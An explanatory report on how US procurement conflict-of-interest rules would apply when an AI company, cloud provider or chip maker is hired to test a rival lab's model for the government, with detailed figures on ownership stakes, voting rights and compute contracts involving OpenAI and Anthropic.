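# Conflicts of interest among frontier AI labs, their investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers when one tests another's model for government

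## What is an organizational conflict of interest, and how could one arise in testing an AI model?

In United States government contracting, a firm has an organizational conflict of interest when its other activities or relationships could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage in competing for that work. Separate rules cover personal conflicts, such as that of an engineer who inspects a supplier while owning its shares.

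Suppose a federal agency wants to know whether a new AI model could help someone break into a power company's computers. The agency lacks the machines and staff to test the model, so it hires a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing at very large scale. The provider owns a tenth of a frontier lab (one of the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models), and a rival of that lab made the model it has to test. Even if nobody cheats, the provider has a financial stake in the result, and the agency is badly placed to check it because it can't run the tests itself.

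### What an evaluation produces, and what a bad result costs

A model evaluation is structured testing of a model's abilities, safeguards or behaviour. To measure hacking ability, testers might give the model access to a copy of a poorly defended network and count how often it gets in. To test safeguards, they try to get the model to give help it should refuse, which is called jailbreaking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had settled a voluntary framework for hacking tests. The text stayed secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

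A test produces a set of scores and a written judgment of what they mean, and both involve a good deal of discretion. The testers choose how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, how long they spend improving their instructions to it, and what counts as success. A model that fails with a basic prompt may succeed with better tools, so a low hacking score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to draw out its abilities.

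Labs have good reason to care about test results, because safety concerns can delay a model or take it off the market. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks, and possibly longer, while it strengthened the model's safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him describing such delays as "costly". Anthropic made that decision itself, without a government test forcing it. In June, however, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to people outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said that the order's scope left it no choice but to switch both models off for everyone. According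 to the company's account in Fortune (2026), research on a possible jailbreak prompted the order, but Anthropic thought the finding too narrow to justify recalling a commercial product. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

So one finding of the kind a hired tester produces can take a lab's best product off the market. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's arrangements a de facto licensing system for AI models. Amodei would go further in one respect. Johnson reports that he suggested new legislation could let a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted.

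The remaining costs are lost sales and a lower valuation. An agency that compares models before it buys will pass over the one that did badly. Investors value a lab on the sales they expect, so a late or distrusted model lowers the value of the lab and of every shareholder's stake. These losses can be far larger than the testing fee. For the provider that owns a tenth of a lab, each $10 billion of that lab's valuation is worth $1 billion, while the testing contract might bring in a few million.

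### The three types of conflict

Federal agencies follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation when they buy, and the rules on these conflicts are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026). They rest on two principles: preventing conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment, and preventing unfair competitive advantage. The three types that lawyers now use came from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which decides many challenges to contract awards. It set them out in GAO's *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995):

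- Biased ground rules: a firm working under one government contract helps to set the terms of another that it may want to win. For example, a lab drafts the test that an agency will use to choose a chatbot, then enters its own chatbot.
- Unequal access to information: a firm's government work gives it nonpublic information that could help it win a later contract. For example, a cloud provider sees a rival's confidential test results while working for one agency, then bids against that rival at another.
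- Impaired objectivity: a firm's interests could bias the advice or evaluation it gives the government. For example, a company grades a model that its own subsidiary built.

Impaired objectivity matters most when one AI company tests another's model, because it undermines the test the agency is paying for. Biased ground rules and unequal access to information distort competition for some other contract, and a safety test may not lead to any purchase. Impaired objectivity is also harder to remedy. A firewall, which stops one group of employees from sharing information with another, can keep a rival's secrets from the sales team. But GAO called firewalls "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity, because the firm's interest in the outcome is the same whichever employees run the test. GAO took the same position in a November 2025 decision, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

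Under one rule in the subpart, an agency must not hire a contractor to evaluate the contractor's own offers (bids), or those of a competitor, "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". Because the rule covers bids, it fits an agency choosing which model to buy better than one checking whether a model is dangerous. In a pure safety test, the contracting officer would have to rely on the general principle against conflicting roles. A proposal of January 2025, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), comes closer to the testing case. Its first example of impaired objectivity is a contractor that reviews products for government approval when the products are its own or those "of an affiliate or of a competitor". This is still only a proposal, and the overhaul of the regulation later in 2025 did not adopt it, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions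 to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*. Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025) compares the old and new texts line by line and shows that the overhaul changed only "shall" to "must" in the rule on evaluators.

The proposal would also loosen the rules by letting contracting officers accept the risk of impaired objectivity when the expected benefit outweighs it and the risk is manageable. The law firm Steptoe describes this as discretion over conflicts that could harm only the government. A biased model test would also harm the lab that built the model, and it is hard to see where the proposed standard for acceptable risk would account for that harm.

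### The contractor, the contracting officer and GAO

GAO's 1995 decision shows what each party does and how all of them can fail to catch a conflict. The contractor is the firm the government hires. The contracting officer is the official who awards and manages the contract, and who must look for conflicts early and avoid, neutralize or mitigate the significant ones before award.

The agency in that case ran health coverage for military families, and it wanted one company to manage care in California and Hawaii under a contract worth more than $2.5 billion. A consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, helped evaluate the bids. One bidder, QualMed, proposed to subcontract the mental health work, worth about $183 million, to Value Behavioral Health. Value Health, Inc. wholly owned both that company and Lewin-VHI. Value Health's outside lawyer drew up a plan to manage the conflict, which kept the evaluators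 from communicating with the sister company and kept their pay independent of the result. The agency's lawyer approved the plan without checking the facts. It omitted the size of the subcontract and the fact that the two subsidiaries shared three of their four directors.

The agency considered the competition nearly tied, and its choice of QualMed relied significantly on Lewin-VHI's judgment. GAO sustained protests by two losing bidders and recommended that the agency end QualMed's contract. It had no evidence that any evaluator was actually biased, but GAO presumes harm once the facts establish a conflict that nobody has adequately dealt with. It also concluded that no plan could have mitigated this conflict, given the value of the subcontract, Lewin-VHI's long-standing role at the agency and the largely subjective nature of the evaluation. An evaluation of an AI model could easily involve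 a similarly valuable subcontract and similarly subjective judgments.

GAO overturns an agency's decision about a conflict only when it finds the decision unreasonable, so it matters a great deal whether the contracting officer investigated the conflict. In May 2025, GAO denied a protest by Lockheed Martin because the officer had given the possible conflict meaningful consideration, according to Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025). Protesters have since had more success, with GAO sustaining three protests over impaired objectivity in about six months, according to Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026).

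The usual protester is a losing bidder who argues that the agency missed a conflict on the winner's side, as in GAO's *Goldbelt Nighthawk, LLC* (2026), a dispute over computer support for the Bureau of Indian Affairs. In AI testing, the company with the most to lose from a biased test is the lab that made the model, but that lab would ordinarily have no standing to protest the award unless it had wanted the testing contract for itself.

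### Attribution, and three kinds of tie

Lewin-VHI itself stood to gain nothing from the $183 million subcontract. It had a conflict only because GAO treated its sister company's interest as Lewin-VHI's own, a step called attribution. GAO acknowledged that the conflict rules do not spell this out, but for biased ground rules and impaired objectivity it saw "no basis to distinguish between a firm and its affiliates". Affiliates are, roughly, firms where one controls the other or the same party controls both. The Commerce Department's standard contract clause, *Organizational conflict of interest* (2010), likewise extends its restrictions to a contractor's parents, affiliates and subsidiaries, and defines affiliation by the power to control.

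Companies in the AI industry can have an interest in one another's test results through ownership, supply or rivalry. A firm that owns part of a lab gains when the lab's value rises. A firm that sells computing or chips to a lab gains when the lab grows and buys more, even if it owns no shares. A rival gains when the lab's model does badly.

The rules treat rivalry, supply and ownership differently. Rivalry needs no attribution because the tester's own interest is at stake, and the rule on evaluators explicitly mentions competitors. Supply ties have drawn attention more recently. The 2025 proposal gives examples in which a contractor advises a regulator while working for a company under that regulator's authority. Steptoe traces these examples to congressional concern about a consulting company that advised the Food and Drug Administration on opioids while representing a major opioid manufacturer.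 The two were supplier and client, and neither had to control the other for the conflict to arise. Attribution matters for ownership ties, and it depends on control. A parent company clearly counts as an affiliate, but an investor with a tenth of the shares and no power to direct the lab probably does not, even if its stake is worth billions.

But the same Commerce Department clause requires a contractor to disclose any facts that might lead a reasonably prudent person to question its impartiality, so the duty to disclose can cover ties to companies that don't meet the definition of affiliate. A contracting officer who learned of the billion-dollar stake would still have to decide what to do about it.

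### Bias in either direction

A tester with a conflict of interest may favour a model or be unfair to it. Ward & Berry describe a contractor that cannot give objective advice because it stands to gain from that advice, or "to make its competitors lose". The cloud provider in the opening case has a motive to be hard on the rival's model. If the agency had asked it to test the model of the lab it partly owns, it would have had a motive to go easy.

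The ties can also create opposing interests. A provider that also rents computing to the rival would lose some of that customer's business if a verdict kept the rival's model off the market. Which interest would be stronger is an empirical question, and the answer could change with each new contract or funding round.

This sort of bias would be hard to spot from the results. A tester that spends three months attacking one model and three weeks on another may report only real flaws in both, but comparing the two reports would still mislead the agency. Harsh testing is not in itself bad for the government, and a motivated rival might find dangers that a neutral tester would miss. That is a fair argument for using a rival, but a weaker one if nobody at the agency can tell how hard the tester looked.

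Federal rules attribute one firm's interests to another mainly on the basis of control, but most ties among AI labs, their investors, cloud providers and chip makers don't involve control. How far the rules apply when one of these companies tests another's model depends on the kind of tie between them and on how much a contracting officer can do about a tie that falls short of control.

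## Who owns part of OpenAI and Anthropic, and what rights come with the stakes?

The largest outside shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic are cloud providers that rent them computers. In mid-2026 Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI, and in November Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic. A contracting officer would also need to know what rights each investor has, because some shares carry no votes, and an investor without votes may still have a licence to the lab's models, a cut of its sales, or a loan that it can exchange for more shares.

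### What the FTC found in January 2025

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, spent 2024 studying three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It ordered the five companies to answer questions under a power that lets it study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its technology staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then public sources put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion.

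The staff found that the cloud providers had significant equity and some rights to share in the labs' revenue. The deals also left open the possibility of a provider buying its partner outright. Providers had consultation, control and exclusivity rights "to varying degrees", which in some cases gave them potential influence over the lab through board seats. The labs had promised to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. Providers could also obtain information unavailable to an ordinary shareholder, including the lab's intellectual property, finances and model performance. The staff warned that a provider might use this information to build competing products.

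The staff combined or anonymized much of what the companies had told them to protect trade secrets, and cautioned that not every term applied to every partnership. The study therefore doesn't show which provider could appoint a director and which could only expect to be consulted before a big decision. A contracting officer could use it as a list of questions to ask the companies.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 has since made many of its contracts public, and Microsoft now reports its dealings with OpenAI as related-party transactions. Amazon has also more than doubled its investment in Anthropic, and Google has invested about thirteen times the FTC's figure.

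### Microsoft's quarter of OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profits. Microsoft then held a 27% stake (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). Later funding diluted the stake to about 25% by June 30, 2026, according to Microsoft's annual report, which calculates it "as-converted", meaning as if every convertible security had already become ordinary shares. Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had promised in total.

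In the same accounts, Microsoft uses the equity method for the stake, which accountants apply when an investor has significant influence over a company but doesn't control it. Under a separate accounting test, Microsoft would have to merge another company's accounts into its own if it had both the power to direct that company's most important activities and a significant share of its gains or losses. Microsoft concluded that it is not in that position with any investment the test covers. Procurement rules also look for the power to direct decisions, so this conclusion is relevant, but Microsoft reached it for financial reporting and it would not bind a contracting officer.

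Microsoft must disclose its revenue from OpenAI because OpenAI is a related party. In the year to June 2026 that revenue was $24.1 billion, including shared revenue, which is nearly twice the total Microsoft had agreed to invest. OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at the end of the year. Microsoft's 25% stake is an imperfect measure of what it would receive if OpenAI closed, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership share.

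Microsoft's remaining rights come from a commercial agreement that the two companies amended in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) set out the main terms:

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts the share at 20%.
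- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

Under the previous deal, the payments depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The amendment removed that condition, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

Microsoft's licence and revenue share would give it an interest in the results of government tests even if it owned no shares in OpenAI. If a test kept an OpenAI model off the market, Microsoft would lose revenue payments and a product it has the right to use, as well as some of the value of its stake.

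Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until it gave up the seat in July 2024. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit from which the company grew, controls the board. A leaked shareholder list from spring 2026 that Particle News described shows the foundation with 25.8% of the company and full control over board appointments. It shows Microsoft with a slightly larger stake, 26.79%, but no control over appointments. The list is weak evidence, though Microsoft's own filings roughly confirm the figure for its stake.

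An investor can also gain influence because a lab depends on it. OpenAI named Microsoft as a risk in a document for investors and warned of the consequences if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. A lab with that worry might defer to Microsoft even without a contractual obligation. By June 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. Outsiders therefore had to piece together its ownership from Microsoft's accounts and from leaks.

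### Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic

Anthropic's listing closed on November 20, 2026, with 1.127 billion shares sold to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published on the first day of trading, gives the holdings of the company's two largest investors from its final prospectus. Amazon had put in about $18 billion, and its 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion. Google had put in about $33 billion, including $10 billion at the time of the listing, and its 1.77 billion shares were worth about $147 billion.

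Five months earlier, nobody outside the companies could have given an agency these figures with confidence. Amazon had not disclosed its percentage stake, and in June Fortune could report only estimates in the mid-to-high teens, based on Amazon's public accounts.

Even the new figure understates Amazon's interest. Amazon invested much of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) puts that price at roughly $2.09 a share for some of Amazon's notes and $5.05 for others. At the lower price, $1,000 of notes becomes about 478 shares, worth nearly $40,000 at $83 each. Amazon has converted only some of its notes. If it converted the rest, it would have about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company, and the extra shares would be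 worth roughly $128 billion.

Lichtenberg reports that the notes can convert only while Amazon's stake stays at or below 12% of Anthropic, and that Amazon chose not to waive this limit for the listing. The limit seems inconsistent with Amazon's holding of 14.6%. Amazon may have acquired some of its shares in a way the limit doesn't cover, or the limit may use a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Fortune's valuation of $1.5 trillion appears to use such a count, which would put Amazon's present shares at only about 11% of the company. The limit is weak protection against a larger stake because Amazon can waive it. It also does little to reduce Amazon's financial interest, because the value of an unconverted note rises with the share price too.

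*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the notes with the shares that suppliers bought at the listing. The suppliers had committed a fixed number of dollars, so a higher price gave them fewer shares. Amazon's notes gave it a claim on a fixed 1.84 billion shares, so each extra dollar on Anthropic's share price added $1.84 billion to the value of that claim. When the price came in at $83 instead of the $74 midpoint of the expected range, the claim gained about $16.6 billion.

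Changes in the labs' value also affect their investors' reported profits. Amazon gained $62.9 billion on its private investments, chiefly Anthropic, between January and September 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has reported a $117 billion unrealized gain on its private stake. A bad test result that lowered Anthropic's valuation would therefore show up in both companies' accounts.

Some of the investors' money is still conditional. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that contracts Anthropic filed in October allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Amazon's further funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, the capacity figures and several conversion prices, which securities rules allow for confidential terms that are not material to investors. An agency that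 hired Google to test an Anthropic model would need to ask for those targets, since a delayed release could cause Anthropic to miss one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Google has an option to buy $10 billion of shares.

### Votes at Anthropic

All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires one when the company wants to change its charter in a way that would harm a class of shareholders, even a non-voting class. This lets the class veto such changes, but not decisions about models, safety or management.

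Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the listing, describes how power over the company works:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except as the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders belong to | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, through a single share | No |
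| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

Lichtenberg attributes control of Anthropic to the co-founders because of their single share. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally has the authority to elect most of the directors, and the founders' 50.1% doesn't count in those elections. The founders, the trust or both together could plausibly control the company. Amazon and Google do not, since they together own 28% of it but can't elect any directors with their shares.

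A nonvoting Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon can't gain votes for itself this way, but the conversion makes its stake worth more to a buyer.

Investors without a vote can still have information and leverage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud marketplaces and keep a fee, and those sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that the arrangements give the providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". It also warned that a provider may learn things about Anthropic's operations that help the provider compete with it. FTC staff had already raised these concerns without naming companies.

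Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to Microsoft's 1997 purchase of non-voting shares in Apple, a competitor.

### Chip makers' stakes

Seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought $26 billion of Class N stock when it listed. Google and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, each committed $10 billion, according to Technopolis News. The remaining $6 billion came from Microsoft, the chip designers AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron, and TSMC, which manufactures chips for other companies. At $83 a share, Nvidia's purchase comes to about 0.9% of Anthropic, and the seven purchases total about 2.4%. Google and Microsoft had already invested in Anthropic, so their total stakes are larger than these purchases.

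Broadcom is also a large lender to Anthropic. Under an agreement that took effect in March 2026, it will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. The rate is 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. A lender gains less than a shareholder when a lab does well, but it can lose as badly if the lab fails. Most of Broadcom's financial interest in Anthropic lies outside its shareholding.

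The leaked list shows Nvidia with 3.47% of OpenAI, but that figure is hard to confirm from Nvidia's accounts. The same list shows SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, with 11.66%.

OpenAI may end up owning shares in AMD, one of its chip suppliers. In October 2025 AMD announced that it had issued OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price passes certain targets. The deal gives OpenAI a reason to want AMD to prosper and AMD a reason to want OpenAI to keep buying. A definition of conflict that covered only investors in labs would include AMD's purchase of Anthropic shares but miss its arguably more important tie to OpenAI.

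### Companies with stakes in rival labs

The table shows the main outside holdings, with the date of each figure.

| Investor and lab | Share of the lab | Date | Money | Votes and other rights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 25% | June 2026 | $11.9 billion paid of $13.0 billion promised | Licence to 2032; capped revenue share to 2030 | Microsoft |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% with all notes converted | November 2026 | About $18 billion | No votes; convertible notes | Lichtenberg |
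| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | November 2026 | About $33 billion | No votes | Lichtenberg |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | 11.66% | Spring 2026 | $64.6 billion committed | Not known | Particle News, from a leak |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | 3.47% | Spring 2026 | Not known | Not known | Particle News, from a leak |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | About 0.9% from this purchase | November 2026 | $10 billion | No votes | Technopolis News |
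| Microsoft in Anthropic | Under 0.6% from this purchase, plus earlier shares | November 2026 | Part of $6 billion | No votes on this purchase | Technopolis News |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Not known | Plan reported April 2026 | $50 billion planned | Not known | Directions on Microsoft |

Microsoft held a stake in Anthropic well before the listing and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on it in the three months to June 2026 (Bort, 2026, *Microsoft logs $3.2B from Anthropic investment, but OpenAI was a mixed bag*). Over the same period, it marked its OpenAI investment down by $600 million. Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal over chips and cloud services. Microsoft objected to that deal but didn't go to court. If Amazon invested the whole sum at the $852 billion valuation that CBS News reported in June, it would own just under 6% of OpenAI.

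Most of these investors also compete with the labs. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same business customers as Anthropic, and Amazon has its own Nova models. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study when she chaired the agency, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

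The same test result could benefit some investors and hurt others, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a harsh government test of Anthropic's best model moved $10 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI. Microsoft would gain about $2.5 billion on its OpenAI stake. It would lose around $50 million at most on the Anthropic shares it bought in November, plus some more on those it bought earlier. Amazon would lose about $1.5 billion on its Anthropic shares, or $2.4 billion including its notes, but would recover about $600 million if it had completed its OpenAI investment. Google would lose about $1.3 billion, though it could win some of Anthropic's customers for Gemini.

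These sums leave out cloud and chip sales, which could outweigh the shareholdings. But they show that owning part of both labs doesn't make a company neutral between them unless the two stakes are similar in size.

Nvidia is arguably a fairer judge of one lab against another than any of the cloud providers, because its known stakes are small and it sells chips to the whole industry. But it would lose if a test led the government to slow the release of powerful models generally, so it has a reason to be lenient with both labs. Comparing its treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic would not reveal such a bias.

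## How do compute contracts tie labs to cloud providers and chip makers?

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft's revenue from Xbox or from search and advertising, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Even if Microsoft sold all its OpenAI shares, it would still have a financial interest in OpenAI as a very large customer. Amazon, Google, Oracle and several chip makers also have long contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and some of those contracts began as part of an investment.

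### How a cloud-credit investment works

A cloud-credit investment is an investment paid partly in computing services, or made alongside the recipient's promise to buy them from the investor. It usually works like this:

1. The cloud provider gives the lab cash, or credits that the lab can spend only on the provider's computers. In return it gets shares, or notes that it can exchange for shares.
2. The lab signs a contract to buy a set amount of computing from the provider over several years.
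3. The lab trains and runs its models on the provider's machines, and pays with the money it received or uses up its credits.
4. The provider records the payments as revenue and keeps its stake.

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for a lab spending a provider's investment on that provider's services, and thought that providers might use it to limit their losses if a lab did badly. In an example with invented numbers, a provider pays $10 billion for a tenth of a lab, and the lab promises to spend $10 billion on the provider's computers over four years. Supplying them costs the provider $6 billion in buildings, chips and power. If the lab pays in full, the provider recovers its $10 billion and has in effect bought its stake for $6 billion.

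In one scenario, the lab's value triples and it buys another $10 billion of computing, which costs the provider another $6 billion to supply. In a second, the lab's value falls to $20 billion, but it pays for everything it promised to buy. In a third, its value falls to $20 billion and it stops paying after the first $4 billion.

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Stake | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
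| Lab grows | +$20 billion | +$8 billion | +$28 billion |
| Lab stalls but pays in full | −$8 billion | +$4 billion | −$4 billion |
| Lab stalls and stops paying | −$8 billion | −$2 billion | −$10 billion |

The lab's promise to buy computing halves the provider's loss if the lab keeps paying. It adds to the loss if the lab stops, because the provider has already built the capacity, although it could recover some money by renting the idle machines to another customer. The provider is $38 billion better off in the best case than in the worst, and $10 billion of that difference comes from the computing contract. If the provider were the tester, an agency that asked only about its shares in the lab would miss about a quarter of its financial interest.

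A lab can promise to buy far more computing from a cloud provider than the provider invests in the lab. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Most of that $30 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or from investors other than Microsoft. The FTC staff found that some partnerships gave labs discounted computing, which would reduce a provider's profit on the contract.

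Some suppliers invest in stages as they deliver computing capacity. In April 2026 Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as capacity under their contracts reaches agreed milestones. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) examines Anthropic's prospectus, which contains these terms. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. Broadcom's notes are more restrictive. Rijo found that Anthropic can use them only to pay its chip rent.

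### What the labs have promised to spend

OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of all signed contracts for AI computing, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which lists $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. It counts each contract at face value, including those that set only a maximum, so the labs may end up spending much less. The figures for OpenAI are less reliable because AIStockWire had to take them from other companies' disclosures, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no public cancellation terms.

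Anthropic's filings show that by November 10 it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, some of which run to 2045. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year after September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Of the $895.4 billion in an earlier version of the filing, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

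The contract amounts also change quickly. In September, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's confidential prospectus carried by KSL, put the company's minimum spending with Microsoft at $31.4 billion. By November 2 the figure was $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The minimum with Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion over the same period. A company that disclosed its ties to an agency in September would have needed to update the disclosure within weeks.

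The table lists the main commitments. AIStockWire reports that Amazon has $248 billion of contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and the table's OpenAI figure for Amazon is that total minus Anthropic's $110 billion minimum. The figures for the two smallest contracts come from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) and an earlier article in the same series.

| Lab and supplier | Amount | Period | Can the lab leave? | Source |
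|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with Oracle | About $300 billion | Not known | Not known | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI with Microsoft | $250 billion | Agreed October 2025 | Not known | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI with Amazon | About $138 billion | Not known | Not known | AIStockWire, by subtraction |
| Anthropic with Broadcom | About $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Not known | Mostly not | KSL |
| Anthropic with Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract | Sean |
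| Anthropic with Google and others, for more Google chips | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery and price | Zinner |
| Anthropic with SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Zinner |
| Anthropic with Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract | Sean |
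| Anthropic with Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | For a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver | Sean |
| Anthropic with AMD | Over $20 billion | Not known | Not known | KSL |
| Anthropic with Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Not known | Not known | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic with CoreWeave | $6.8 billion, as reported | Several years | Not known | Cape Fear Advisors |

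A large contract doesn't always give a supplier a strong interest in a particular test. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and it must pay Google and Amazon any shortfall in its spending. Those minimums wouldn't fall if a bad result kept an Anthropic model off the market for three months. The providers would lose only if Anthropic bought less on top of the minimum, declined to renew, or ran out of money. It is unlikely to run out quickly, since it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, so a long ban could leave it unable to pay the minimums.

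From early 2027, Anthropic will be able to end its agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, which makes SpaceX more exposed to bad news. An agency judging a supplier's interest would need to see the cancellation terms as well as the contracts' total value.

Public filings don't reliably show every contract. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November prospectus with what its partners had filed in 2026 and counted 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and data-centre owners. Both sides had named each other in only four of them: those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale. Akamai, which runs a large network of servers, disclosed its contract with Anthropic, but Anthropic didn't name Akamai in its prospectus. Anthropic did name Nvidia, which hadn't named Anthropic in its own filings.

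### How much suppliers depend on one lab

Companies publish the contracted revenue they have yet to earn, often called the backlog. Microsoft's rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion three months later, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. OpenAI made its $250 billion promise in between. Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, puts OpenAI's share of the new total at 45%, which is about $281 billion.

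OpenAI's share has probably fallen since then. On its July call, Microsoft (2026) reported a backlog of $678 billion, up 84% from $368 billion a year earlier, or up 25% excluding OpenAI. If none of the earlier backlog came from OpenAI, the rest would have grown to $460 billion, leaving $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. This is a minimum, because any OpenAI contracts in the earlier figure would make its current share higher. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show a total backlog of $677 billion at the end of September, almost unchanged.

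Microsoft's past sales depended much less on the labs. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers that don't build frontier models.

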